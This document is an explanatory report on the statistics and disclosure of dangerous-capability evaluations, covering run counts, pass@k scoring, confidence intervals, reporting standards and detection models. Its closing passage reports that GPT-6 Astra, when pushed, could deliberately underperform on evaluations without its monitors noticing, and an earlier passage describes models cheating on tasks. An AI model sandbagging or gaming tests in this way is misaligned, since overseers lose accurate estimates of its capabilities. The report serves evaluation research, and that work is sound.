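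n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

Showing that an attacker with 30 attempts has less than a 50% chance of success takes 130 runs, and showing that the chance is below 5% takes 1,753. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy cyber range cost $168. At that price, 14 runs cost about $2,400, 130 runs about $22,000, and 1,753 runs about $295,000.

The 79% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, that the attacker can recognise a success, and that failures cost nothing. Changing these assumptions makes a large difference:

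| Situation | Chance that 30 attempts pay off |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, recognisable success | 79% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught | 34% |
| The model always breaks into 5% of targets and never into the rest, and the attacker has one target | 5% |
| The attacker can't tell which of 30 answers is right and picks one at random | 5% |

In the third situation, an attacker who tried 30 different targets would again have a 79% chance of success. The last situation is closer to that of a novice who can't check laboratory protocols. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 79%.

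### The cost of each mistake

The right level of confidence depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is L times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + L). If L is 19, the cutoff is 5%.

However, ruling out a rate at 95% confidence does not bring the probability of danger down to 5%. That probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. Suppose the model's true success rate is either 20%, which is dangerous, or 5%, which the developer considers acceptable. After 14 failures in 14 runs, the probabilities are:

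| Probability of the 20% rate before the test | Probability after the test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 45% |

The top row is the only case where the test is good enough to justify going without safeguards. If the previous model came close to the threshold and the new one is clearly stronger, 14 failures offer little reassurance.

Some developers allow for error by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of its capability levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, but after more testing the company judged that the model was still below the capability level.

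Developers sometimes decide that a high score is not enough to conclude that a model crosses a threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if Anthropic had stated before the test what result would change its mind.

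### What developers disclose about repeated attempts

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how seven companies reported repeated attempts. Anthropic reported pass@30 scores for hacking puzzles and pass@5 for long virology tasks. OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking puzzles and often pass@1 for tests of whether a model could improve AI systems. Google DeepMind and Meta did not mention repeated attempts, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu reported no tests.

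For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI used consensus@32, which takes the most common of 32 answers. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, that answer will almost never be the most common, although the chance that at least one of the 32 is right (pass@32) is 81%. Consensus suits a user who can't tell which answer is right, but an evaluator who wants to know about rare successes won't see them in the score.

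The institute's 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to early June, gives more detail on hacking tests. The right-hand column below shows the highest success rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, for a task the model never solved.

| Model | Test | Runs per task | Rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Simulated networks | 16 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 3 | 63% |
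| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 10 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Firefox exploits | 5 | 45% |
| Muse Spark | Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | at least 30 | 10% |

By this standard, only GPT-5.5's network tests and Muse Spark's puzzles had enough runs to rule out a 20% success rate on a single task. Averages over many tasks are more precise but can hide the result on a critical task. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute lists the tools, the prompting and an extended reasoning mode, but not the number of attempts.

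The choice of k can also make a score vary widely between repeated evaluations. OpenAI estimated GPT-5.5's pass@12 on hacking puzzles from 16 runs of each puzzle. A puzzle with no successes then scores 0, and one with a single success scores 75%. If a model's true success rate on a puzzle is 5%, its true pass@12 is 46%, but it would score 0 about 44% of the time and at least 75% the rest of the time.

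Token budgets and intervals are harder to find. The Future of Life Institute lists limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens for GPT-5.5, which come from AISI's external tests. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, labels some of the error bars in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as 95% intervals and the others as standard errors.

OpenAI gives 95% intervals for some of its tests of how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In another of these tests, the model passes only if it resists all n attacks in a series. This test applies the reasoning behind pass@k to safeguards and shows that a developer can report how a model performs against a persistent attacker.

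### What STREAM and OpenAI's playbook ask for

STREAM contains 28 criteria, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer partly meets the criterion on uncertainty by giving a confidence interval or a similar measure, and fully meets it by also stating the number of runs. Other criteria cover the cap on tokens or time, the sampling settings, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer chose those scores before testing. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, since one dangerous answer may matter more than the average.

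STREAM leaves the choice of uncertainty measure to the evaluator, so a developer could comply by reporting an interval that leaves out the noise from the choice of tasks. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers have enough information to see its flaws.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None of the developers fully described its elicitation or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. On a virology test that all three used, only Google DeepMind gave labelled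 confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

The 2026 disclosures suggest some improvement, especially in the number of attempts. But the Future of Life Institute still finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, and it gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is written for outside evaluators and puts more emphasis on agents. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating a capability, testing safeguards or comparing models. It also asks them to describe the scaffold, which it calls a harness, and to give the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, they should call the score a lower bound.

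The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. At $168 per attempt and a 5% success rate, each success costs an average of $3,360. It is more useful to ask whether an attacker would pay that much than whether 5% sounds low.

Evaluators should also report how they checked for cheating, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating. The treatment of cheating mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the playbook's list of details to report does not include confidence intervals, so an evaluator could follow it and still leave readers unable to tell a real difference from noise.

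AISI's published Zero Energy results include the number of runs, tokens, hours and cost, which is close to what the playbook recommends reporting on budgets. OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but following its advice on elicitation tends to make those models look more capable, and therefore more dangerous.

### Detecting a threshold late

A test can also miss a threshold because it contains too few tasks at the right level of difficulty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem mathematically. They put danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity, r, at each level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. If the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests have not yet revealed the crossing is:

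exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of still missing the crossing when the true level reaches 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. In another scenario, evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, so the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6:

| Testing | Chance of a miss, sensitivity 2 | Chance of a miss, sensitivity 0.5 |
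|---|---|---|
| Constant at every level | almost 0% | 8% |
| Drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% in both columns. Good tests below the threshold don't help, because a model can pass them all without having crossed it. Testing only above the threshold is also risky, because evaluators would get little warning as models approached it. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests of more severe dangers.

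In the formula, if a model solves a task with probability p, then n independent runs add −n × ln(1 − p) to the integral. Fourteen runs at a 20% success rate add about 3.1, which reduces the chance of a miss to 4.4%. Repeated runs can't help at a level where the evaluator has no tasks.

The numbers are illustrative. The model assumes no false alarms and that a test that misses a capability will keep missing it. In practice, a later run of the same test may detect a capability that an earlier run missed, so regular retesting would catch some of the crossings that the model counts as missed.

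Bova and colleagues also warn that a developer facing a deadline may dismiss the first sign of danger as a false positive. One success among many failures is easy to dismiss this way, even when it is genuine.

### Cost, time and secrecy

Critics argue that companies' published results often don't support their safety claims, because the companies don't explain why apparently strong scores still indicate safety. For example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Google DeepMind may have had other grounds for considering the model safe, but these scores can't rule out expert-level knowledge.

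Developers have reasons to limit testing and reporting. Long cyber runs are expensive, and most evaluators could not afford 1,753 of them. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams work on companies' reports under intense time pressure from commercial schedules. Publishing test questions about weapons could help attackers and let the answers leak into training data. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes only summary statistics so that developers can't tune their models to particular tasks. It may also decline a test that lacks protection against harmful use.

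These reasons justify withholding some details, but not most of the missing ones. The number of runs, the token cap and the confidence interval would give an attacker little help, and the evaluator already has them or can calculate them. Cost can explain why a developer made only five runs, but not why it left that number out of the report. STREAM lets the developer show hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

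Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh many kinds of evidence together, since the science is young and a rigid cut-off could be wrong. They suggest that developers publish in advance which results would signal a substantially higher risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretation. That seems a fair compromise, because readers could then see when a developer had changed its interpretation and ask why.

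### Precise scores from weak elicitation

More runs can't make up for weak elicitation. STREAM gives an invented example in which a model averages 47.3% over ten benchmark runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, but scores 63.7% with a better scaffold, more computing time and the best of five answers. A hundred runs in the original setup would narrow the 95% interval to roughly 46–49%. If the rule-out threshold were 60%, the developer would confidently clear the model, although an attacker with the better setup could take it past the threshold.

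The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. When the test's creators, SecureBio, asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably reached the ceiling of the easier format. Repeating that version would have made the 59% estimates more precise but would still have hidden o3's advantage.

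OpenAI's playbook treats avoidable under-elicitation as "a measurement failure". An evaluator with money for 50 runs may do better to spend some of it testing several scaffolds, prompts and token budgets, then use the best setup for the final runs. The evaluator should choose that setup using tasks separate from the final evaluation, to avoid inflating the score.

A model that underperforms on purpose would be harder to deal with. In tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI did not find that the model does this of its own accord. If a model did, all its runs could be low for the same reason, and the interval around its score would be narrow but too low.
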